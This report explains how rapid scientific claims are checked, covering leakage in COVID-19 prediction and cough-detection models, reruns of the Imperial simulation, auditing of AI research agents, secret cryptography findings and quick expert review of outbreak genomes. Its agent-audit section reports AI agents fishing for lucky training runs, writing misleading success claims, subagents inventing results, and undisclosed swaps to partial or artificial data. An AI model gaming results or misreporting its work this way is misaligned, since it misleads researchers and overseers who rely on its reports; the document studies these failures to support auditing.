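Leakage can also come from the choice of model. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model, each of which predicts correctly for 70% of patients, and tests them all on the same 100 people. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best one would score about 80% on average by luck alone. Real versions share many mistakes, so luck would raise the best score by less, but the effect grows with the number of versions. The team should choose a version using one set of patients and report its accuracy on another.

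The strongest protection is external validation, which means testing a model on data from people and places that were not used to build it. But Roberts and colleagues found a paper that reported an external test on a public dataset that already included both datasets used to train the model. Only 12 of the 61 papers they reviewed had a truly external test.

### Other hospitals, predicted risks and simple alternatives

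Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their living review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, four times. The last update covered papers up to February 2021 and included 731 new models or tests of existing ones. By then they had stopped appraising diagnostic models, so their final ratings covered the other 606. They rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

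The most common fault was too little data, which affected two-thirds of the 606 models. The median model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it predicted. With so few patients, a model can fit chance patterns that do not recur in others. But a quarter of the 606 models had no serious fault except in the statistical analysis, which the researchers could have fixed without collecting more data.

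A high risk of bias means that the reported accuracy is probably too high, and only a test on new patients can show by how much. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on 411 patients at a London hospital. Seventeen of the models were new, and five were older scores for other illnesses. The team compared the models with single measurements that doctors already had.

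| What the score predicted | Best single measurement (AUC) | Best model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Oxygen level on arrival: 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Death in hospital | Age: 0.76 | No consistent advantage over age |

No model consistently guided decisions better than the patient's oxygen level or age. One of the two scores that reached 0.78 was NEWS2, which British hospitals were already using before the pandemic. The data came from one hospital and included 115 deaths, so the estimates were imprecise and some models may have had a modest advantage. Still, a hospital already using NEWS2 would have lost little by keeping it that spring.

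Comparing a model with a simple alternative can also reveal a problem that external validation misses. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. For example, their models could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at new hospitals. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could pass an external test partly by recognising men. A form that records the patient's sex would provide the same information, so comparing the model with the form would show how much the X-ray adds.

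A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risks. If it doubles every patient's true risk of death, its AUC stays the same, but a hospital that sends everyone with a predicted risk above 20% to intensive care would use beds for patients whose true risk is just over 10%. Calibration checks for this by comparing the predicted number of deaths with the actual number.

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on about 47,000 hospital patients in 18 countries. The best at ranking patients was the 4C Mortality Score, which British researchers had built from the records of 260 hospitals. Its AUC was 0.80, but on average 29% fewer patients died than it predicted. If it predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number would probably be somewhere between 21 and 239. A model by Xie and colleagues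 was much closer on average, with 4% fewer deaths than predicted, but its range was 21 to 428. Good average calibration across many hospitals therefore says little about any one of them.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. A hospital can compare a model's predictions with its own recent deaths and adjust the predicted risks up or down. It has to repeat this as treatments, variants and vaccination change, sometimes within months.

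### Detecting COVID-19 from a cough

In late September 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from a cough recorded on a mobile phone. *AI can detect asymptomatic COVID-19 infections in recorded coughs* (Chu, 2020) reports that the model identified 98.5% of people with confirmed COVID-19, including every infected person without symptoms. The researchers were working on an app. A cheap test for people who did not know they were ill would have been very useful.

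The cough recordings came from volunteers who used a website. Freethink's *Cough-analyzing AI detects asymptomatic COVID-19 infections* reports that the team took about 2,500 recordings from people with COVID-19 and 2,500 from healthy people, trained the model on about 4,000 of them and tested it on the rest. This was an internal test, so any difference between the two groups of volunteers could have raised the score in both training and testing.

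*Harnessing Smartwatch Microphone Sensors for Cough Detection and Classification* (2024) reports that the model had a specificity of 94.2%, meaning it correctly cleared that share of uninfected people. If 10,000 people used the app and 2% were infected, it would find 197 of the 200 infected people and wrongly flag 568 others, even if the model's reported sensitivity and specificity held. Only about one in four positive results would be right.

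Other teams reported similar success. By July 2022, 44 of the 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound gave an AUC or a similar score above 0.90. That count comes from *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) by Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, who carried out the most thorough test of the idea as part of the British government's pandemic response.

Between March 2021 and March 2022, Coppock and colleagues recorded 67,842 volunteers in England coughing, breathing out sharply and reading a sentence aloud. Of these, 23,514 had tested positive in a laboratory. Some volunteers came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms, and the rest came from a population survey that tested people at random. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more closely correlated among the volunteers (0.66) than in a random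 sample of the population with 2% infected (0.15).

When the team split the volunteers into training and test groups at random, as earlier studies had done, their best model had an AUC of 0.846. When they then matched the test group so that each combination of age, gender, recruitment source and symptoms had equal numbers of people with and without COVID-19, the AUC fell to 0.619.

A smaller example shows why matching has this effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people with COVID-19 have a cough, and so do 200 of 1,000 people without it. A model that detects only whether someone has a cough would have an AUC of 0.85. To match the groups, researchers could keep 200 people with a cough and 100 without one from each group. The model would then flag 200 of the 300 people in each group, and its AUC would be 0.5.

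Matching is a harsh test, because COVID-19 causes coughs and a model that detects them is detecting something relevant. But people already know whether they have a cough, so a recording is useful in practice only if it adds something to a questionnaire. To check this, Coppock and colleagues also simulated a general population and compared recordings with questionnaires.

| People tested | Sound alone (AUC) | Symptoms and personal details (AUC) | Both together (AUC) |
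|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, split at random | 0.846 | | |
| Volunteers, matched | 0.619 | | |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| Simulated population from another team's data | 0.68 | 0.79 | |

The questionnaire did better than the recording. Adding sound to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, a statistically significant increase, so the paper's title slightly overstates the case against sound. But the combined model was not consistently more useful in practice, and some of the predictive power that sound retained after matching may have come from differences in where people recorded themselves.

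The team did not test MIT's own model, and their volunteers caught later variants of the virus. But some of their matched groups consisted of people without symptoms, so they did test the most valuable part of the claim. The AUC was consistently around 0.62 in the matched groups.

How much a weaker test matters depends on what people do with the result. Coppock and colleagues measure this in infections prevented. If each infected person would infect one other, and everyone who tests positive isolates, the benefit per person tested is

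*πs*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *π*)(1 − *t*)*c*,

where *π* is the share of people infected, *s* is the sensitivity, *t* is the specificity and *c* is the harm of isolating one person, counted in infections. The first row below uses the claimed accuracy for the 10,000 app users. The second uses a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75%, which a model with an AUC of about 0.74 could give.

| Accuracy of the test | Net infections prevented if isolation does little harm (*c* = 0.02) | Net infections prevented if it does more (*c* = 0.2) |
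|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 182 | 44 |
| AUC of about 0.74 | 69 | −394 |

With the weaker test, 2,450 uninfected people would have to isolate, so the app would do more harm than good unless isolation was a very small burden on them.

Readers could have suspected the problem earlier. In a cough collection by Han and colleagues, 84% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others. On those figures, a model that detected only whether someone had symptoms would have an AUC of about 0.68. When Coppock and colleagues tested Han's model on its own test data, it scored 0.66. The model did no better than one that detected only symptoms, though this does not prove that it relied on them.

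### Why the checks came late

Reviewers criticized the models' design very early, but tests on patients took much longer. Wynants and colleagues ran their first searches on March 13 and 24, 2020 and published their review on April 7. They recommended none of the 66 models covered in their first update for use.

| Check | What it needed | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Wynants: design of the first 31 models | The papers | April 2020 |
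| DeGrave: X-ray models at new hospitals | Public X-rays | October 2020 |
| Gupta: 22 models at one hospital | 411 patient records | December 2020 |
| de Jong: eight models in 18 countries | About 47,000 patient records | July 2022 |
| Coppock: coughs and other sounds | 67,842 new volunteers | December 2022 |

In December 2024, Damen, Arshi and colleagues published *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, which reports a validation for low- and middle-income countries. The first models had appeared more than four years earlier.

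Some of this delay was unavoidable, because patients first have to recover or die. But developers also made testing harder than necessary. Of the 381 new prognostic models in the last update of Wynants's review, 262 were published without the underlying equation. Gupta's team had to leave out models for this reason. *Virufy* (2020), an early cough study, reported that other teams often kept their recordings private, which made their models hard to judge. Many researchers also preferred to build their own models, so doctors had hundreds of similar models and very few comparisons on the same patients.

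Researchers had enough computing power and patients to test models on new people. Each of DeGrave's main models took about five hours to train on one graphics card. Gupta's hospital admitted 411 patients in 90 days, so ten such hospitals with a shared protocol could have found as many in nine days, and learned who survived about a month later. Researchers could agree on such a protocol and the data permissions before the next epidemic.

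For diagnostic models, the delay meant that the need had largely passed. Laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, so Wynants and colleagues stopped appraising those models. In their third update, the last to include diagnostic models, they found that researchers had checked the calibration of only 5% of all the models on outside data.

Some models were in use before anyone had checked them independently. Wynants and colleagues mention doctors using models that had no scientific publication, and websites offering risk calculators while the papers were still under review. A review of published papers cannot show how many such models there were or what harm they did. *Project Achoo* (Ponomarchuk, Burenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers at the Russian company Sber had released an app by July 2021 that combined recordings of coughs, breathing and speech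 with a symptom checker. Good results from such an app would not show that the recordings helped, because the symptom questions might account for most of its accuracy.

According to *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, imaging models could do less harm because hospitals did not routinely diagnose COVID-19 from scans. The review judged only 12 of 463 papers to be mature.

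Wynants and colleagues name eight prognostic models that performed adequately in a study at low risk of bias, and suggest testing them further. The models use predictors such as age, oxygen level, existing illnesses and routine blood tests. Xie's model is one of the eight because it did well in Gupta's test, even though its original study had serious weaknesses.

The 4C Mortality Score is not among the eight, but *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* recommends it as the only COVID-19 score with enough good evidence for clinical use. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* reports that its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.753, at another group of hospitals. The reviewers disagree about how to weigh the way a model was developed against its later results. For a hospital that has to choose quickly, the later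 results matter more, provided it checks the predicted risks against its own patients' outcomes.

### Leakage when an AI agent runs the study

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, still cites pandemic-era AUCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging and describes the tools as reliable support for doctors. An AUC alone cannot justify that description, because models that used shortcuts also scored highly on their own data.

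AI research agents can cause leakage in new ways. For example, an agent with web access may find the answers to its own test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that leaked answers explain at least part of the high scores of agents that search the web and write reports. It recommends testing these agents on a closed collection of documents and asks companies to disclose what their agents searched for and read.

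*ADRA-Bank* (2025) found almost no effect from a different kind of leakage, in which an agent reads papers published after the one it is being tested on. Telling agents to ignore later papers changed their accuracy at finding sources only from 25.18% to 25.27%, but agents may not follow such an instruction. In a more convincing test, one of Google's agents did about as well on papers from after March 2025, which were published after the model's release, as on the whole set.

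Neither result comes from medicine, but the second test suits an epidemic well. A language model's training data may include a published case and its diagnosis. Researchers can rule this out by freezing the model on one date and testing it only on patients admitted afterwards.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two AI research systems for leakage by adding known amounts of noise to the data. The noise set a reference score, and a result well above it would have suggested that a system had used the test answers. The paper reports no leakage, as it defined the term, in The AI Scientist v2. The other system, Agent Laboratory, slightly exceeded the reference score in one run. But it tested its method on only part of the data in one study and created an artificial data set in another, and neither of its papers disclosed this.

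In a medical study, such a substitution could make a test on real patients meaningless. Comparing the number of people in the reported test with the number in the original records takes a few minutes and would show if some were left out. An artificial data set could have the right number of people, so the hospital still has to confirm that it treated the people listed.

Software can search an agent's records for signs of leakage, but people still have to check what it finds. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI systems, used a detector set to raise too many alarms rather than too few. The detector raised 348 alarms across seven tasks, and none was a real leak. Agents set off some of them by using the phrase "ground truth" for practice cases they had invented. The detector searches for telltale words and file names, so it could miss a leak that contains none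 of them, such as a patient who appears in both the training and test data under different numbers.

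## Rerunning the analysis and auditing an AI research agent's work

Even when the patients are real and the test data were kept separate from the training data, someone other than the author still has to repeat the calculation. How long this takes depends much more on the kind of claim than on how hard the result was to produce. A result that took an AI system a week to produce may take someone else a second to check, or it may be impossible to check for a year.

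### How quickly a stranger can check

Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error by hand. Anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a few seconds, without trusting whoever found them or knowing how they did it. Most scientific claims made in an emergency are harder to check. The times below are rough estimates.

| Claim | How a stranger checks it | Time | What the check leaves untested |
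|---|---|---|---|
| These are the factors of a number | Multiply them | Seconds | Whether the same method works on larger numbers |
| This theorem has a formal proof | Run a proof checker | Minutes to hours | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| These data give this result | Rerun the code | Hours to days | Whether the data and assumptions are right |
| Patients given this drug do better | Collect new data | Weeks to years | Whether the same is true of other kinds of patient |

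A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker rejects any gap in the reasoning, however confident the accompanying text sounds, but it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. Suppose an AI system proves that a hospital's bed-allocation program never puts two patients in the same bed. A program that never gave anybody a bed would also satisfy that statement. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), warns that formal proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which human experts often have to check. A reader with only an hour should therefore use it to check the statement, which may be a few lines long, and let the computer check the proof.

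Proofs in ordinary prose can go wrong in the same place. Woodruff and colleagues explain that the cryptography preprint had a fatal flaw because its definition required a property to hold always, while its construction only made it hold almost always. They also recommend having a model write code to test a conjecture on small cases. This takes little effort and can find a mistake, but it cannot prove a general claim. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 it equals 41 × 41.

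Many medical claims, including the one about statins, need both a rerun and new data. Authors can sometimes make their claims easier to check. For example, a team whose model predicts deaths could give a third party its predictions for this week's patients, and anyone could score them a month later without seeing the model.

### The Imperial College simulation

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report based on a computer simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The report influenced the British government's decision to order a lockdown a week later. Nobody outside the team could rerun the simulation, because the code was not public. Ferguson said he had written it more than 13 years earlier to model influenza, and that it consisted of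 thousands of undocumented lines.

The team released a tidied version in late April, and many professional programmers were scathing. They complained that the code was hard to read, had too few automated tests and could give different results when run twice from the same starting point. Some concluded that governments should disregard its results.

The complaint about differing results was partly justified. The simulation uses random numbers to imitate chance in who infects whom, so separate runs should differ, and researchers normally average several. But two runs that start from the same seed, the number that fixes the random sequence, should match exactly. If they don't, the program has a bug. How much the bug matters depends on whether it changes the results more than chance does.

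Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, reran the released code with Imperial's settings. By the end of May he had reproduced the report's main tables, with most of his numbers within 5% of the originals. This was good evidence that the published figures came from the model and did not depend on a single unusual run. The rerun could not rule out a mistake that affected every run, because Eglen's runs would have contained it too. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to read the code closely or write a separate program.

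The rerun did not test the model's assumptions either. The report assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. In an epidemic that nobody tries to slow, deaths are roughly proportional to that figure. If the true figure had been 0.45%, the estimate should have been about 255,000, but Eglen would still have got roughly 510,000.

To test assumptions, researchers have to vary them and see how the results change. Edeling and colleagues did this for the Imperial model in 2021 and found that 19 of its 940 inputs had the most influence, and that the model could magnify uncertainty about those inputs by up to 300%. A reader in March 2020 would have learned more by asking how the projected death toll changed with the assumed death rate and speed of spread than by examining the quality of the code, which attracted much of the criticism.

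Eglen finished his check more than ten weeks after the report appeared, and for about half of that time the code was not public. Other models were even harder to check. Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026), in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, cite an audit that reproduced only a small fraction of the COVID-era modelling studies it sampled.

### How AI research agents' results have held up

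AI research agents can document their code and supply a script that repeats the whole analysis, which may avoid some of the problems that Imperial's critics found, but this does not make the agents' conclusions sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, computing time for experiments, and a separate $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work on a conference's 1-to-6 scale. One agent's paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

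Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misreported experiments. They did find five cases in which subagents, which do work delegated by a main agent, had invented or misstated results. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five before the final draft. The agents also dropped attractive claims when their experiments produced evidence against them.

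The weakness was in the reasoning. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect a change in a model's data, found that they failed and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The argument is like testing five drugs on a few patients each and concluding that the disease is untreatable. Rerunning every experiment could have produced the same numbers without giving anyone a reason to believe the conclusion. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. David Africa, an author of the other original paper, complained that these often obscured what the agent had done.

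Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found less honest reporting. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

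Both write-ups nevertheless implied success. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also gave too little credit to the existing work the methods drew on. Their descriptions of the methods misled readers by leaving out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both, though Owen and Bye note that the descriptions were not directly untrue.

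In the other study, Kirgis and colleagues also used Sol to repeat one of their two tasks, and it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Sol may have behaved differently because Owen and Bye gave it a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper. Two small studies are too few to confirm this, but an agent's good conduct on one task doesn't justify skipping the audit on the next.

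Neither study gives a general success rate. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single human method. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions. Their graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred the graders' own approach. The team also disclosed, as a possible bias, that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Both studies were about machine learning, where an agent can run its own experiments. In medicine, an agent usually has to rely on data that other people collected, so it has fewer ways to find its own mistakes.

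*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, The AI Scientist, that had more success with referees. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The referees knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

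That workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Three papers with a 70% chance each would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, so one success in three is not strong evidence of quality. People had also picked the most promising work at each stage, partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Someone judging an urgent claim cannot assume that anybody has done this. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations, experimental errors and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. They judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. AI models have improved greatly since then, so newer systems may make fewer such errors, but a referee who reads only the paper will still miss many of them.

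### How to audit an agent's study

It is best to arrange an audit before the agent starts, because the agent may not save all the evidence. Gozzi and colleagues asked an agent to simulate 18 possible dates for closing schools. The agent did this five times with ordinary programming tools and five times with a framework that saves the settings, random seed and output of every simulation. With ordinary tools, it kept the raw results in only three of the five attempts. The framework cost 1.8 times as much as ordinary tools on this task, but it was cheaper in a separate vaccination study, averaging $2.98 a run compared with $4.89. These costs are a poor reason to go without records when a government is deciding whether to close schools.

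The auditor should ask for the logs, the code, the raw data and a list of every run, including the ones the agent discarded. Authors are least likely to volunteer the discarded runs, and those can matter most. If an agent tries many analyses of a useless drug and reports only the one that showed a benefit by chance, rerunning that analysis will reproduce the false result.

Authors sometimes have good reasons not to publish logs. One agent in the Kirgis study saved an access token, a kind of password, among its project files, and logs from a hospital could contain patients' details. In such cases an auditor can read the logs on site. An AI company may control what an auditor publishes. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning when METR tested the model, but required the right to review and approve the report (METR, 2026).

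The rerun should start from the raw data, because an agent can change a result while cleaning the file. In the statin study, suppose the agent counted patients as statin users only if the hospital had recorded a dose on their second day, and dropped 40 users who died before then. Rerunning the code on the cleaned file of 2,000 patients again gives death rates of 8% for statin users and 16% for the others. Restoring those 40 patients raises the rate for statin users to 15% (80 of 540), and most of the apparent benefit disappears. Comparing the number of patients in the two files would show that 40 are missing.

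Asking the agent the same question again produces a new analysis, not a rerun of the first. Gozzi and colleagues gave an agent their vaccination question four times. It chose the same kind of model each time, but different vaccination rates, start dates and numbers of simulations, because the question didn't specify them. Repeating the question is useful because a conclusion that changes between attempts must depend on one of those choices. But agreement between attempts doesn't show that the conclusion is right, since they may all share the same mistake.

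Next, the auditor compares the write-up with the logs and tables. Gozzi and colleagues print one of the agent's vaccination reports in full, including several small slips. The agent wrote that rapid vaccination beat a combined strategy "on every metric", but its own table shows that both strategies kept hospitals within capacity every day. It referred to "a few months" of partial closures, although it had simulated eight weeks. It also reported a peak of 94,781 hospital patients in the scenario without vaccination, which Gozzi and colleagues note is more precise than the assumptions justify. None of these slips changes the main conclusion, but similar ones could matter in a report about a drug's dose.

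A long report may contain hundreds of factual statements, too many to trace in an emergency. The auditor can number them, pick some at random and trace each one back to the data or logs. If a share *p* of all the statements is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is about

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the 95% upper limit on the error rate when the sample contains no errors. The limit is about 10% for a sample of 30 statements, 5% for 60, and 1% for 300. At five minutes per statement, checking 60 takes five hours. A single error among the 60 would raise the upper limit to about 8%.

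An error rate under 5% can still include a dangerous mistake. If a report has 200 statements and a random sample of 60 are all correct, the other 140 could plausibly contain eight errors, and one of those could be the dose. The auditor should check every statement on which the decision depends and sample only the rest. Sampling also cannot find what the author left out. Even if every sentence in Sol's write-up had been accurate, the reader would not have known about the repeated runs.

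It may be unclear whether some runs are acceptable, and the result may depend on how the auditor counts them. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in hours of human work, but had flagged the model's behaviour in some attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An auditor should decide how to treat doubtful runs before seeing how each choice changes the result, and should report the alternative results if they differ this much.

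### When the method is secret

Sometimes researchers have a good reason to withhold everything an auditor would need. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already informed the US government. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

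Publishing the details could have helped attackers before organisations had time to replace the affected systems. But because the details were secret, the public had to judge the discovery by who vouched for it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies issued a joint statement on December 2 confirming that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. They too saw no immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid.

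These confirmations make the discovery more credible because the agencies employ specialists and have little to gain from endorsing a false alarm. But they are not fully independent, because the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which is also reassuring, although the companies did not specify in their statement whether they found the same ones.

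Outsiders could also look at what the insiders did. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense they would have had little reason to take on if they doubted the findings. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their own replacement, while Britain kept its existing deadline of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. The public could not tell from these decisions which systems were weak or how weak they were.

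Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to stop people from spending each other's money, still fell almost 14% on December 3, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By December 5 it had dropped below $41,000, about half its price on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The fall is evidence that investors were worried, but it does not help anyone judge the discovery, because most investors had only the same brief statements as everyone else. Some of the month's decline may have had other causes.

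The missing details mattered more for some decisions than for others. Organisations had to adopt the newer standards eventually, so moving early would waste little even if the weaknesses proved minor. But someone deciding whether to sell bitcoin needed to know whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin's own algorithms, and the statement did not cover this.

Specialists can resolve such questions quickly when a company publishes its work. Rumours circulated for two weeks in November about an AI discovery in cryptography, including false claims that it had broken RSA, one of the most widely used systems. On November 30 Anthropic released four papers about the newer standards. One described a theoretical attack using a quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of this type of cryptography. By the next day cryptographers were explaining that the attack posed no immediate threat,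 as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The US agencies' warning a day later contained so little detail that readers could not tell whether it was about the same papers, and Whitehouse had to explain that it was not.

An earlier result was even easier to check. HAWK was a proposed system, not yet in use, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The attack broke a deliberately weakened version, set as a challenge, in a few hours. Anyone with the code could run it and see whether it worked. That did not test the full-strength system, so the conclusion that HAWK itself was much weaker than expected still rested on calculation.

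Anthropic published a second result that day, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack would need far too much computing power for anyone to run. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains that this made the attack much harder to verify, and that the improvement might disappear once somebody worked out all the details.

A public challenge could also test a method that a company wants to keep secret. An independent expert would publish a problem that nobody can solve with known methods, and the company would return an answer that anyone could easily check. This would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the company could afford to run the attack. Otherwise, a few outside specialists could examine the work in confidence, then publish their names and a list of what they checked.

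## Getting fast review from experts and from AI

Rerunning an analysis tests the calculations, but specialists are usually still needed to judge whether the study could have answered its question, and in an emergency they may have only hours or days. They can often explain immediately what a piece of evidence shows, but they have been much less successful at predicting which findings will hold up. AI systems now review papers too, in some tests for less than a dollar per paper. They find many real errors, but they also report errors that don't exist, and different AI reviewers often miss the same things.

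### Ways to get a quick judgement

Journals' fast tracks speed up ordinary peer review, but fast-tracked COVID-19 papers still usually took days or weeks, partly because editors had to find referees. In April 2020, a group of publishers including PLOS, eLife and the Royal Society set up a shared list of researchers who promised to review COVID-19 papers quickly. These referees also agreed to let journals pass their reports to one another, so that a rejected paper would not have to start review again.

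The editors of *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, a journal that MIT Press launched in 2020, picked out preprints that looked important or potentially harmful instead of waiting for authors to submit. They asked specialists to review these preprints and published the reviews. This approach focuses specialists' time on the preprints where a mistake would matter most, but a reader who finds a preprint elsewhere may never see its reviews.

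A newer route to fast review is Public Health Alerts, which the journal *NEJM Evidence* runs with the infectious disease centre CIDRAP. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, Public Health Alerts published a detailed report on 10 of the 11 people infected (CIDRAP, *Public Health Alerts*, 2026). The report came out on May 20 (Outbreak Observatory, 2026), about two weeks after the first genome of the virus became public.

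Anyone can comment on a preprint, so it can attract a wider range of criticism than a few referees would, as the Psychonomic Society pointed out during the pandemic. But medRxiv was then posting 50 to 100 COVID-19 preprints a day, too many for volunteers to read closely. Critics look hardest at work that affects their own, as they did with the Surgisphere papers, so a lack of criticism is not a sign that a preprint is sound.

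### What experts could tell from the first genomes

Journalists often need an answer the same day. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, helps them get one by collecting short comments from specialists. In May 2026 it asked two specialists about the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius for its *expert reaction to first complete sequence of the hantavirus*. The outbreak was caused by Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people.

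The experts had one genome, from a Swiss patient. Laubscher had posted it on a virology forum on behalf of Swiss laboratories, under the title *Complete sequence of Orthohantavirus andesense virus* (2026). The US CDC's alert, *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026), dates the post to May 7.

A hantavirus genome has three segments, and two strains can swap segments to produce a new variant. The two experts, Damien Tully and Piet Maes, found no sign of this, because all three segments were closely related to those of viruses from the same known lineage. The virus also differed only slightly from those in a 2018–2019 outbreak in Argentina, so they could reassure people that it had not changed dramatically. Maes had run his own comparison that afternoon.

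Tully said one genome could not show how much the virus varied between patients, how fast it was changing, or whether rodents had infected people once or several times. Maes added that it could not show whether this patient had caught the virus from a rodent or from another person, which mattered greatly to everyone else on the ship.

Tully also said that comparing genomes from several patients would help settle the question. Nearly identical genomes would suggest recent spread between people, while more varied ones could mean separate infections from animals. The Medical University of Innsbruck (2026) lists an analysis of several genomes dated May 10. In a report with data to May 13, WHO (2026) described nearly identical genomes from different patients as support for spread on board, so the experts' uncertainty had lasted less than a week.

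The genome had pointed to a lineage from Chile or Argentina, but WHO later ruled out infection in Chile because the first patient fell ill too long after visiting the country. That check needed only the travel dates and the virus's maximum incubation period.

Press coverage could easily lose the experts' caveats. Moran (2026) accurately reported in *First cruise ship hantavirus genome points to zoonotic spillover* that the genome was consistent with a virus from its natural host. But someone who read only the headline might have concluded that the genome showed how the patient became infected.

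Within days there was a second outbreak, this time of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola virus. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared it on May 15. Three days later, *Initial genomes from May 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (arambaut, 2026) presented the first three genomes on the same forum. Five experts commented on them in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to initial genomes of the Bundibugyo virus*.

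The most useful conclusion, that the virus was the Bundibugyo type of Ebola, was also the most certain. Rapid tests for the more common Zaire type had been negative, but a broader test had pointed to Bundibugyo, and the genomes supported that result. David Matthews of the University of Bristol warned against assuming that the licensed vaccine, designed for the Zaire type, would protect well against Bundibugyo.

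The origin of the outbreak was less certain. The three genomes resembled one another and differed from 34 genomes from the outbreaks of 2007 and 2012. Several experts concluded that the virus had probably jumped once from an animal and then spread between people in both countries. Charlotte Houldcroft of the University of Cambridge said that working out how long it had been spreading would take more data. Miles Carroll of the University of Oxford expected the initial target to be 500 samples.

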